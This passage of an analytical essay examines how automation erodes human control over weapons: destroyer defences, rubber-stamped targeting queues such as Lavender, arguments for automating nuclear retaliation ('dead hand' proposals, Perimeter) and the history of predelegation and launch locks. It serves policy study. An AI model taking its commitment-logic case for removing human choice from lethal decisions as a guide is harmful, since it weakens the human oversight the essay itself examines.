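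A source of information that does not pass through the same software would remove much of the difficulty. Thales, which makes the Crotale air defence system, says a recent upgrade includes an infrared camera that lets operators see whether a radar contact is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone. This is a manufacturer's claim, but the idea is sound. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a warning of five American missiles in 1983, had a comparable check, because he thought a real attack would involve more. A navy that wants its captains to have a choice can buy such cameras and teach captains what a real attack would probably look like.

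### Permissions that nobody takes back

The navy could have introduced the destroyer's automatic defences in small steps. At first the software only labels aircraft, and the captain decides everything else. After a year of accurate labels, the navy lets the software use them to aim the gun, which saves several seconds. Then a drone nearly hits another ship, and the navy allows captains to use automatic fire in dangerous waters. The strait counts as dangerous waters, so automatic fire becomes routine there. The watch team now has less to do, so the navy reduces its size. Finally, headquarters connects the ship's reports to its strike-planning software so that staff no longer have to retype them.

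Each of these changes has a good reason, and an officer with the proper authority approved each one. But nobody considered whether software should be able to take the country from a radar contact to a recommended strike on the mainland with only two hurried approvals.

Bode and Watts found this kind of gradual shift in their catalogue. Over several decades, upgrades passed more of the work of detecting, ranking and engaging targets to machines, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. Their remaining job is small but very difficult. They may watch a screen for hours with little to do, then have seconds to recognise and correct a mistake by the system, using skills they seldom practise.

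Control can be lost without any change in the law. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" at an appropriate level before missile defences use lethal fire, but according to Bode and Watts nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for many years, thinks the law has had minimal effect, since a person sitting at the console is enough to satisfy it. The missile crew has kept its formal authority, as the skeptics' weak claim predicts.

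Bode and Huelss think such routines also change what armed forces consider acceptable. While diplomats in Geneva have spent years debating what meaningful human control should require, engineers and crews have been answering that question in practice, mostly without discussing it in those terms. Bode and Huelss argue that the availability of armed drones similarly led some states to treat targeted killing as an acceptable use of force.

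Kahn's essay makes the good counterargument that armed forces may keep delegating a task to a machine because doing so works. When an F/A-18 takes off from an American aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps his hands off the control stick because the flight computer handles the launch more safely than he would. Under the flight manual, he must stay out of the loop but monitor closely. Few people would say the Navy has lost control of its aircraft. Kahn argues that human control at every moment has never been the normal standard for military machines, and that armed forces can manage the risks through testing, training and rules because they have unusual power over the people who use their machines.

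The catapult is a favourable case, though, because every launch is much like the last and no enemy is trying to make the computer misread it. In a strait full of fishing boats and decoys, the Navy has far less reason to assume that a permission that worked last year will work today.

Armed forces sometimes reverse these steps, so critics also go too far if they say this never happens. After Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, new rules required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Commanders can therefore restrict a system when they want to, but in this case they did so after three airmen had died. The restriction was also risky, because incoming ballistic missiles leave crews little time to ask for permission. If the first serious failure in the strait starts a war, restrictions imposed afterwards will come too late to prevent it.

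### An illusion of control

So far, the officer has lost control mostly because of circumstances. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach strategic management and behavioural science at the US Army War College, argue that overloaded officers would hand control to the machine themselves.

Hill and Gerras dispute the optimistic view that people and AI together will outperform either alone. Even if each is good at different parts of a decision, they argue, a slow component can spoil a fast system. While the regional commander studies one recommended strike, the information behind the next ten gets older, which makes those recommendations worse, and the queue keeps growing.

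Hill and Gerras take their analogy from the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Two women in a factory wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that moves faster and faster. When they can't keep up, they hide chocolates in their mouths and hats. The supervisor finds no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster. Hill and Gerras say officers in a high-intensity war would be in a similar position. Everyone who might help them would be overloaded too, and military culture discourages giving up, so the officers would improvise.

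Commanders might improvise by bundling decisions. Suppose the regional commander faces forty recommended strikes and approves them all as a "coastal defence package". He may not notice that the target of strike 31 is an early-warning radar, whose loss the coastal state would probably interpret as preparation for a much larger attack. He would then have authorised the most escalatory act of the day without knowing it. Officially he is in the loop because he approves the strikes, but Hill and Gerras would say that in practice he is on the loop, only supervising the machine.

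Officers might also accept recommendations without the scrutiny that procedure demands, or quietly change the system's settings. A staff officer could shorten the queue of decisions by lowering the priority of some, hiding detail, or letting the machine handle more cases alone. Each change eases the officer's workload but creates a problem for someone else later. Because the system's parts depend closely on one another, small deviations could combine in unexpected ways. Hill and Gerras say the result would be at best an "illusion of human control".

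Most of this is a prediction from psychology. The main evidence offered from actual war concerns Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One intelligence officer spoke of another 36,000 targets waiting. Another user said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one person could get through 36,000 targets in 200 hours. At an hour each, it would take about 17 years of full-time work. Two accounts cannot establish how typical this was, and these officers were choosing targets in a war already under way, not deciding whether to widen one. But the example suggests that a long queue can make people rush even when no missile is incoming.

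Hill and Gerras assume that officers cannot slow the pace of decisions, but a commander usually has some say over how many strikes he wants in a day. He can demand fewer recommendations, forbid bundling or turn the software off. In War Room's *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, two of Hill and Gerras's colleagues at the War College, draw on many wargames and similarly urge leaders to stay engaged. They warn against letting machines rush people into choices that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous. The two sides' real disagreement is over whether commanders would slow down while losing ships to an enemy who had not.

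One can accept that control can be lost without being given away and still not know what to do about it. Hill and Gerras think that machines able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable, and that a machine designed to limit risks to people might even choose more compassionately than a human with a decision aid. They do not conclude that armed forces should keep humans in the loop whatever the consequences. Bode and Watts see the loss of control as a reason for new international law.

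### How to tell whether the choice is real

The rate at which officers reject recommendations is an obvious measure of human control, but it is ambiguous by itself. An officer who approves 99 recommendations out of 100 may not be scrutinizing them, or the software may be excellent.

Suppose that 10 recommendations in every 100 are wrong. One officer rejects 9 of the wrong ones and 1 of the 90 correct ones. Another rejects 1 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones. Both reject 10% of all recommendations, but the first catches nearly every error, while the second rejects wrong and correct recommendations at the same rate and might as well be choosing at random. If officers are choosing effectively, the share of wrong recommendations they reject should be higher than the share of correct ones they reject.

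An armed force could measure this in exercises by inserting recommendations it knows to be false, varying the time officers have to respond, and recording how long a proper check takes. If officers catch most of the errors at two minutes and almost none at twenty seconds, the deadline is preventing them from making a real choice. If they do badly even with an hour, the problem is more likely to be what the software shows them or how much they trust it. Giving some of them an independent source of information would help to separate those two explanations.

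Skeptics should expect officers to keep catching errors under pressure, or to notice that they can't and slow down. Critics should expect officers to refuse fewer of the machine's recommendations as the queue grows, while still signing the approvals. Bode and Watts's catalogue lists reaction times and numbers of targets but not refusals, so it can't show which prediction is right. Records of refusals would help, as would records of how crews set their systems, especially of how often commanders switched off an automatic mode before anything went wrong.

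## The case for automating retaliation on purpose

Officers who cannot keep pace with a machine lose control unintentionally. A smaller group of strategists thinks a government might have good reason to give up some control openly, because an enemy may doubt a threat that a frightened person has to carry out.

Suppose the coastal state announces that its missile battery will fire on any warship that comes within five miles of the shore. The destroyer's captain may not believe it, because the officer in charge of the battery knows that firing would bring American bombers. Then the state announces that the battery now fires by itself at any ship inside the five-mile line. If the captain believes this, he can no longer count on the officer to hold fire.

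The commitment argument for automating retaliation goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy. Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car has a good chance of winning, provided the other driver sees him do it.

A threat of nuclear retaliation can be doubted for the same reason as the battery's threat. Once a country's cities are in ruins, firing back saves nobody there and may bring a second salvo, so a president might decide against it. An enemy who expects this has less to fear from attacking. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that leaders can make such threats more believable in several ways, including putting forces on high alert and letting lower officers launch. A person still has to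 choose to fire in all of these cases, but a computer could remove most of that choice. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who writes that a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

People would still have to build the machine and switch it on, and they might keep a way to cancel a launch. That would make the machine safer, but it would also bring back some doubt about whether it would retaliate, because the enemy could hope that somebody would cancel the launch.

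### How much retaliation is enough

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if his victim does not retaliate and loses 100 if it does. If the chance of retaliation is *q*, his expected gain is 10(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 10 − 110*q*. This falls below zero when *q* is greater than 1/11, so a chance of retaliation just over 9% is enough to deter him. In general, if he stands to gain *G* or lose *L*, the threshold is *G*/(*G* + *L*).

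Now suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the president will survive the attack and be able to send an order, and a 15% chance that the president would then send one. That makes the chance of retaliation 7.5%. The attack is worth 1.75 to the attacker, so he goes ahead. If a machine had a 90% chance of retaliating, whether or not the president survived and was willing to order it, the attack would be worth −89.

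With these numbers, the attacker should hold back if he thinks there is even a 2% chance that the machine is switched on. If he were certain that no human would retaliate, the threshold would be about 10%. But the low threshold also weakens the case for automation, because a country with submarines that would survive the attack, and a president with a one in five chance of using them, already deters this attacker without a machine.

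The attacker also leaves false launches out of his calculation. He faces that risk whether or not he attacks, so it does not affect his choice, though it might persuade him to make concessions to get the machine turned off. The defender has to count it. Suppose a real attack would do the defender 1,000 units of harm, and a false launch would do the same because the enemy would fire back. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the machine removes it entirely, the machine prevents 1 unit of harm a year on average. If it also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of launching by mistake, it adds 2 units, leaving the defender worse off even though every attack has been deterred.

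So when the two disasters are equally bad, the machine is worth having only if it prevents more attacks than it causes false launches. Nobody knows either number. The defender can't observe how many attacks the machine has deterred, and with a risk of 1 in 500, decades would most likely pass without an error whether or not the machine was a good idea.

### Trying the threat on Members of Parliament

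Schelling's argument is about what an opponent believes, so Joshua Schwartz of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Horowitz asked people to take the opponent's place. Their three experiments used a scenario set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry out the threat. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. British and American intelligence has confirmed in this version that the AI system is on.

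The first experiment, in September 2023, used 800 British adults. Schwartz and Horowitz found that those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the chance of an accidental launch over 13 points higher. Twenty percent of the automated-threat group strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group.

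The second experiment, with about 1,060 adults, left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

YouGov surveyed the third sample, 117 Members of Parliament, in October 2024. They read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, at around 39%. This fits poorly with the commitment argument, which predicts that people will back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought an automated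 weapon would give them a better excuse to offer voters. If the excuse explains the result, automation made them more willing to back down without making the threat more credible. With so few MPs, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

A leader may be able to get much of the benefit just by making an explicit threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also reports MPs' reactions to a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3% after the vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit threat that Putin would control and 39.1% after an automated one. Making the threat explicit therefore raised their estimate more than automating it did. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because every MP read the vague warning first, but it suggests that automation adds little to an explicit threat.

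The experiments can't show what a cabinet would do with Russian missiles on alert, because survey respondents don't have to live with the result. The scenario also removed one of the hardest problems for a government making such a threat, which is proving that it has automated its weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this problem in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for the national security magazine War on the Rocks. A state would not want to share the code, since an enemy might find a flaw in it, and it would have an incentive to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

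The experiments also test a different kind of threat from automatic retaliation. In the scenario, Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons first in order to protect a conquest. People already find a threat to answer a nuclear attack easier to believe, so automating it might add less credibility. Schwartz and Horowitz leave that question to later research.

### An American "dead hand"

The best-known proposal for such a system focuses more on whether a president could retaliate in time than on whether he would want to. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, which War on the Rocks first published in August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that new weapons are leaving American leaders too little time to respond. Both men had taught nuclear command for the US Air Force. They cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after its launch. An enemy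 who thought he could destroy the command system before the president gave an order might be tempted to try.

Lowther and McGiffin suggest that the president could choose his responses ahead of time. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin say this would go well beyond the Soviet Perimeter system, which required signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. The American system would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so it might fire before any had landed. That would save time but give up the best evidence that an attack was real.

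Lowther and McGiffin offered automated retaliation as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or place its own missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same short deadline and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin said their primary concern was not which option the country chose, and that AI might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". After a mostly hostile response, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man and that people hold AI to a standard of perfection no human meets.

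*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years after the original article, makes a firmer and more detailed case. It proposes that a new president work through many possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the closest choice and let him decide. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. During a crisis, he could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy he had done so, the same tactic as in Schelling's steering wheel example.

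This proposal has an advantage over the present arrangement, in which a president would have only minutes to choose. Lowther and McGiffin say that presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. A choice made over several days with advisers might reflect the president's judgment better. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the AI would have no authority to decide, because it would only match the attack to his earlier choice, but matching also requires judgment. If the president planned for one missile from North Korea and for hundreds from Russia, somebody or something has to decide which plan is closer to three missiles from an unidentified submarine. His choice could also be out of date by the time of an attack.

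Using automatic mode only in a crisis would, in theory, greatly reduce the risk of a false launch. A machine with a 1 in 500 chance of error over a year would have about a 1 in 13,000 chance over a two-week crisis, when the danger of a real attack might be far higher than usual. This is probably the strongest case for automation. But errors may not occur at a steady rate, because a crisis brings unfamiliar conditions and gives an enemy more reason to interfere.

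Lowther and McGiffin want several algorithms of different designs to check each piece of data, with a human stepping in if they disagree. If three algorithms were each fooled independently by one harmless event in 1,000, all three would be fooled by only one in a billion. But if one harmless event in 100,000 produced a satellite image that would fool any algorithm, all three would be fooled at least 10,000 times as often. It therefore matters more that the checks are independent than how many there are. The American warning system already uses radar to confirm what infrared satellites detect, and Lowther and McGiffin want to keep that kind of redundancy.

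General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks of the 2019 article. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told a conference at Georgetown University, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He said nobody was a stronger supporter of bringing AI into the Defense Department, but he called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision" and said the technology was immature and needed a lot of time for testing.

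Better technology could eventually answer the second objection but not the first. Lowther expected it to answer the second, and compared AI's likely progress with the seven years it took to reach the moon after Kennedy set the goal. In 2025, after six more years of progress in AI, Shanahan still held that the decision to launch must stay with humans. He also warned that a state could cause instability merely by appearing to reduce human oversight of its nuclear weapons. This matters for the commitment argument, because the announcement meant to deter an enemy might frighten that enemy into acting before the machine was switched on.

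Christopher Ford, a former senior State Department official on arms control, sees a narrower role for automation. In Ford (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, he doubts that leaders would let a machine start a nuclear war, and thinks AI would be bad at deterrence because deterrence depends so much on the fears and values of the people involved. But once an all-out nuclear war has begun, he sees "some logic" in letting machines hunt down the enemy's remaining weapons as fast as possible. He compares this to a ship's crew switching its guns to automatic under missile attack. But it would be hard to know that the war really was all-out, and a government that wrongly concluded this after a few explosions could destroy its last chance of a ceasefire.

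### Why distrust might not prevent it

The commitment argument gives a government a strategic reason to automate retaliation even if its officers distrust machines. Skeptics of flash war expect such officers to keep machines out of the gravest decisions, but the government could overrule them. The argument also complicates Singer's claim that leaders are too attached to their own judgment to give it up, because a leader might use that judgment in peacetime to decide that he would be stronger in a crisis if he could not choose whether to retaliate.

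An unreliable machine might even make a more effective threat. Members of the public in the first experiment thought an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear could help persuade the target to back down. An officer who wants nuclear weapons to be reliable and a ruler who wants to frighten his neighbours could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test results.

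In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz say that a state might automate because it fears a first strike, expects to lose a conventional war quickly, or is already losing one. They still think most leaders are unlikely to automate a launch, and the MPs' answers suggest that the benefit would be small. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The skeptics' prediction therefore looks fairly safe for the United States, though its submarines may be as much the reason as its officers. Lowther thinks competition with Russia and China could still change American minds, because in his experience "fear and self-interest trump morality".

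A ruler who wants the benefits of automated retaliation but shares his officers' distrust of it could lie about having it. If even a small suspicion that the machine is on would deter an attacker, a convincing announcement may be enough without any machine. The skeptics would then be right that humans still held the authority to launch, but the other side would have to plan as if a machine held it.

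## Does the always/never requirement keep machines out of nuclear command?

A ruler who only pretends to have automated his missiles keeps them under human orders, and he has a practical reason to prefer this. He wants the missiles to fire whenever he properly orders it, even after a surprise attack, and never to fire by accident or on anyone else's word. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because steps that serve one demand often damage the other. Skeptics of flash war rely on the "never" demand, arguing that a government that cannot tolerate one mistaken launch should not trust a machine it cannot fully predict. But to meet the "always" demand, someone or something must order retaliation when the leaders are dead or cut off, and a machine could do that.

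### Three demands on one weapon

The conflict appears even in the simplest safeguard, the rule that two people must act together. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) report in *Pressing the Button* that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea, about which little is known, claims to use such a rule somewhere in its launch procedure.

Suppose each of two officers has a 1% chance of failing to carry out a valid order, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to launch without one. If both must turn a key, a valid order fails about 2% of the time, but the chance of an unauthorised launch is 1 in 100 million. If either key is enough, a valid order fails once in 10,000 times, but the chance of an unauthorised launch is about 1 in 5,000. Requiring any two of three officers would reduce both risks compared with relying on one officer, but only if the three fail independently, which they might not, because one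 warhead could kill them all.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by Feaver and Geers, turns the always/never dilemma into a trilemma by adding the demand that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than ordinary ones. A general who can launch after losing contact with Washington can also launch without authorization at other times, so strengthening "always" weakens "never". A coded lock would prevent an unauthorized launch, but it would also stop the general from retaliating if an attack had destroyed the transmitter meant to send him the code. Reserving the order for the president strengthens civilian control but makes the whole arsenal depend on one person's survival. Feaver and Geers quote a 1978 Defense Science Board study, which concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the attack killed him or try to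 escape, "but not both".

The political scientist Scott Sagan thought political leaders had asked the armed forces to do the impossible. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he says the forces had to be able to destroy a huge variety of targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, even after a nuclear attack, and never have a serious accident. Sagan judged that they had done worse than the public knew, but better than anyone should have expected.

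The US military now measures part of the "always" requirement. Its Strategic Command uses a figure for the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry out every step it requires, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). A crew member who hesitates or doubts the order lowers that probability. Replacing crew members with equipment might raise it, so a planner who looked only at this number would have a reason to automate.

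### The authority that presidents gave away

American presidents dealt with the risk of their own deaths through predelegation, which meant authorising commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower began in the mid-1950s with weapons for air defence, and on 22 May 1957 he authorised wider use for emergencies when there was no time to reach him. He approved the detailed instructions in late 1959. William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government records declassified, describes how closely Eisenhower supervised the drafting in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001). The president feared that an officer might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that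 he had shown them to nobody else.

The instructions covered large attacks, such as a major assault on an area occupied by major US forces, but not border skirmishes. A commander's authority ended as soon as he could reach the president or a successor. Bombers, unlike ballistic missiles, could be recalled in flight, and the version for the Atlantic commander, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, told him to warn crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets.

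A commander's freedom to use nuclear weapons depended on the target. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised the rules for President Johnson in a memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. Senior commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers, or against submarines about to launch missiles at the United States, without consulting anyone. For other attacks they had to make every effort to reach the president first, as long as this did not endanger their commands. If Soviet forces attacked only American troops overseas, a commander who could not reach the president could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but not against Soviet territory. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had instructions to strike the Soviet Union.

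Between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders held authority of this kind, according to Feaver and Geers. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Gerald Ford renewed the emergency instructions on 9 August 1974, the day he took office. At least four presidents agreed to let someone else decide whether to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, which counts against Singer's claim that leaders do not surrender the most important decision they will ever make. They were reluctant and set conditions, but they thought an enemy could otherwise disable the arsenal by killing the president.

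The authority went to people, which supports the skeptics, but the instructions sometimes left those people little to decide. By 1964 the instructions, code-named "Furtherance", called for an all-out attack on the "Sino-Soviet" bloc. In a note from that March, which the National Security Archive (2018) published, a general explained that this meant every country in the bloc except Yugoslavia. The main American war plan already let a president spare China if only the Soviet Union had attacked, but the commanders who would act for a dead president did not have that option until October 1968.

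That month Johnson's advisers recommended a change, and he approved it the next day. According to Burr's *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012), commanders could now order a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The National Security Archive has notes of the meeting, which show that the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the change and that Walt Rostow, Bundy's successor, called the old arrangement dangerous. The Archive's 2018 account says that under the old arrangement commanders first had to confirm nuclear explosions on American soil, but the 1968 notes describe a plan that answered even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

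So for at least four years, a general could have been the human in the loop for a response that Burr calls "nearly automatic". He might have disobeyed, but his orders did not require him to consider whether China had done anything or whether the attack was an accident, and a computer with the same instructions would have had the same flaw.

Some officers wanted more freedom than their instructions gave them. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who then ran Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower's later instructions covered only attacks that had begun. A machine might have protected civilian control better than LeMay, because it could not have decided to strike early unless someone had written that into its rules.

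This secrecy is a reason for caution about official assurances. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement, and Johnson did not correct the record. Burr says even officials writing top-secret studies of weaknesses in the command system could not freely discuss the instructions. The government declassified the first important documents only in 1998. A present-day pledge that humans control nuclear weapons may well be true, but it is weaker evidence than the government's actual orders, which outsiders may not see for decades.

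Nobody outside government knows whether predelegation survives. Feaver and Geers report that the United States planned in 1976 to revoke at least some of the provisions, but the public record does not show whether it did. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that unnamed sources said in 1998 that some elements still existed, and that the White House would not comment.

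### Locks, and the officers who disliked them

Predelegation moves authority down the chain of command, but Lewis and Tertrais stress that authority is different from the physical ability to use a weapon. In most nuclear-armed states a leader holds the authority, while the people who could physically fire the weapons are much further down. Locks and two-person rules are meant to keep them from acting alone. One such lock, the permissive action link, stops a weapon from being armed without a code from higher authority, which moves the ability to use it up the chain.

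Kennedy ordered such locks on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether US or allied forces would fire them. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, explains that Washington wanted to keep control of weapons physically held by its allies. It also wanted to place small nuclear weapons near the West German border, where Soviet troops might capture them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Guarding against mad American generals was not the main purpose of the locks.

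Many officers objected to the locks. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough already. Bellovin, a computer scientist who has researched the locks' history, says the Pentagon worried greatly that a faulty lock or procedure would make a weapon unusable. American missile submarines went without the locks, known as permissive action links, according to the Naval Submarine League. A submarine may be out of contact when war begins, and a captain who needed a code might be unable to fire his missiles.

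The best-known story about this attitude comes from Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later founded the disarmament group Global Zero. He said the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with a page from the 1973 technical manual, according to which the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. He adds that crews left the switches at zero during the launch procedure, and that the checklist had no step for entering another code.

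The manual supports Blair on how the switches were set in peacetime, but the claim about launches rests partly on his memory and on the absence of a step from the checklist. According to the manual, the panel released a "secure code" when a crew member turned a switch. The zeros may have been only a switch setting, with the equipment sending a different code, which would make the Air Force's denial literally true.

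Where the crews got the code matters more than which digits it used, and this part of the story is reliable. Strategic Air Command's history for 1977, which Blair quotes, describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch control centres and end their "independent launch capability". Until then, crews had the means to unlock their missiles inside their own bunkers. Afterwards, they needed a code from higher authority.

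It is less clear that the episode shows officers resisting control. Bellovin points out that Blair's story is about equipment that controls the missile, while a permissive action link is built into the warhead. Blair also says the 1977 change was made because Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. That meant letting one crew member sleep on duty, so the command needed a technical substitute for two people watching each other. In the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, the author recalls hearing that the Air Force had chosen its locks without outside pressure.

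The record therefore shows that officers had a strong preference for "always", but would relax it when a lock brought them something they wanted, such as weapons closer to the front or smaller crews. Skeptics expect the military's demand for reliability to keep machines out, and an officer who fears that a lock may jam will also distrust a launch computer that may crash. But the same demand would favour the computer if engineers convinced him that it would carry out a valid order more reliably than a crew. The objection that the computer might launch by mistake comes from "never", and on locks at least, it was often civilians who pressed for that.

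### The Soviet answer

The Soviet answer to the same problem was Perimeter, the system that Lowther and McGiffin wanted the United States to go beyond. They mention two of its conditions, signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. According to Lewis and Tertrais, someone must also switch the system on first, and a person remains in the decision-making loop.

Writers often call this system "Dead Hand", which causes confusion. Lewis and Tertrais use that name for a separate Soviet concept that nobody put into practice, while Feaver and Geers use it for a system that provided for retaliation once it detected physical signs of a nuclear strike.

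If Lewis and Tertrais are right, the Soviet Union considered a "Dead Hand" but settled for a system with a person in it. That may be better evidence for the skeptics than anything in the American record. In 1957 no computer could have done what Eisenhower asked of his commanders, so his choice of generals is weak evidence of whether he would have refused a machine. The Soviet Union probably had a more realistic choice between a person and a machine, and it still kept a person. But this is only one decision, and Lewis and Tertrais do not say why the "Dead Hand" went no further.

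Perimeter also resembles American predelegation more than its reputation suggests. Both provided for retaliation after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. In the United States, a senior commander would judge whether the situation met those conditions. If Soviet equipment checked the conditions and passed on only the result, the person in the loop would have little independent evidence to dispute it. His presence satisfies the weak claim, but the strong claim depends on what he could see and how his superiors had trained him to respond.

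Such a system could also make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death does not have to launch as soon as a radar reports incoming missiles. He can turn Perimeter on and wait to see whether the report is true. Automating part of the "always" requirement might therefore help meet the "never" requirement. This works only if he trusts the system and it does not mistake something else for a nuclear attack while he waits.

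Lewis and Tertrais wrote about Perimeter in the present tense in 2019, but outsiders cannot check whether Russia keeps it running in peacetime, which sensors it uses now, or whether newer software has taken over part of the human's work. An adversary that wanted to know whether a human could still stop a launch would have to rely on what Russians say.

### What "never" can and cannot rule out

If the president were lost in a nuclear war, someone or something else would have to take command, and a machine is one of several options. Under the American rules of succession, the presidency passes to the vice president, then to the leaders of the two houses of Congress, then to cabinet members. Feaver and Geers think this could be too slow in a nuclear war, and doubt that more than a handful of these people would be ready to manage one. Command could instead pass to the secretary of defense and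 then down through the officers, but if contact with several of them came and went, the country might have more than one acting commander in chief. British prime ministers leave a handwritten letter in a safe on each missile submarine, for the captain to open if the government is gone.

An automated system has one real attraction for a civilian leader over these candidates: it would follow his instructions exactly. That would also be its main danger. Under the Furtherance instructions as they stood in 1964, a machine would have attacked China in response to a Soviet strike, whereas a general might have hesitated.

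Machines also weaken the two-person rule, because one misleading signal could cause the same error in two copies of a program, just as it could in all of Lowther and McGiffin's algorithms. If such copies replaced the two officers in the earlier example, the chance of a wrongful launch would be close to 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100 million. Much of the value of having two people is that an officer may refuse to turn his key even if he cannot explain why he doubts the order.

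The time available to respond may matter more than either of these considerations. Feaver and Geers argue that nuclear commanders would probably have had enough warning to think before responding, so giving authority to people made sense. In a cyber attack, by contrast, the damage may be done before a commander can gather any evidence, and they expect some automated defence to be inevitable. By the same reasoning, if a nuclear attack left a general too little time to judge what was happening, giving him authority in advance would no longer help. His government would have to either build forces that could wait or let equipment respond.

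In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Paul Davis, a former senior Pentagon official, proposes that planners assume a US nuclear response could reasonably be delayed for many hours after a surprise attack. He would use that time to restore contact with a president or successor and let them deliberate, and would allow predelegation only as an option during high alert. On this view, "always" means that retaliation will come eventually, and a machine that could order it within seconds would add risk for little benefit.

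Some states cannot interpret "always" so patiently. Arceneaux, a political scientist who studies nuclear command in Russia, China and North Korea, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended escalation more likely, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line. Switching on an automated system that early would carry a similar risk. But Horowitz argues that governments that fear a first strike or distrust their own officers have more reason to accept it.

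## Does launch on warning already leave the decision to the sensors?

Launch on warning is a government's plan to fire its missiles before a surprise attack can destroy them. A human leader still has to order the launch, but the only evidence of the attack comes from satellites, radars and the computers that process their signals. Nothing has exploded yet, so the leader cannot check the computers' warning against actual damage.

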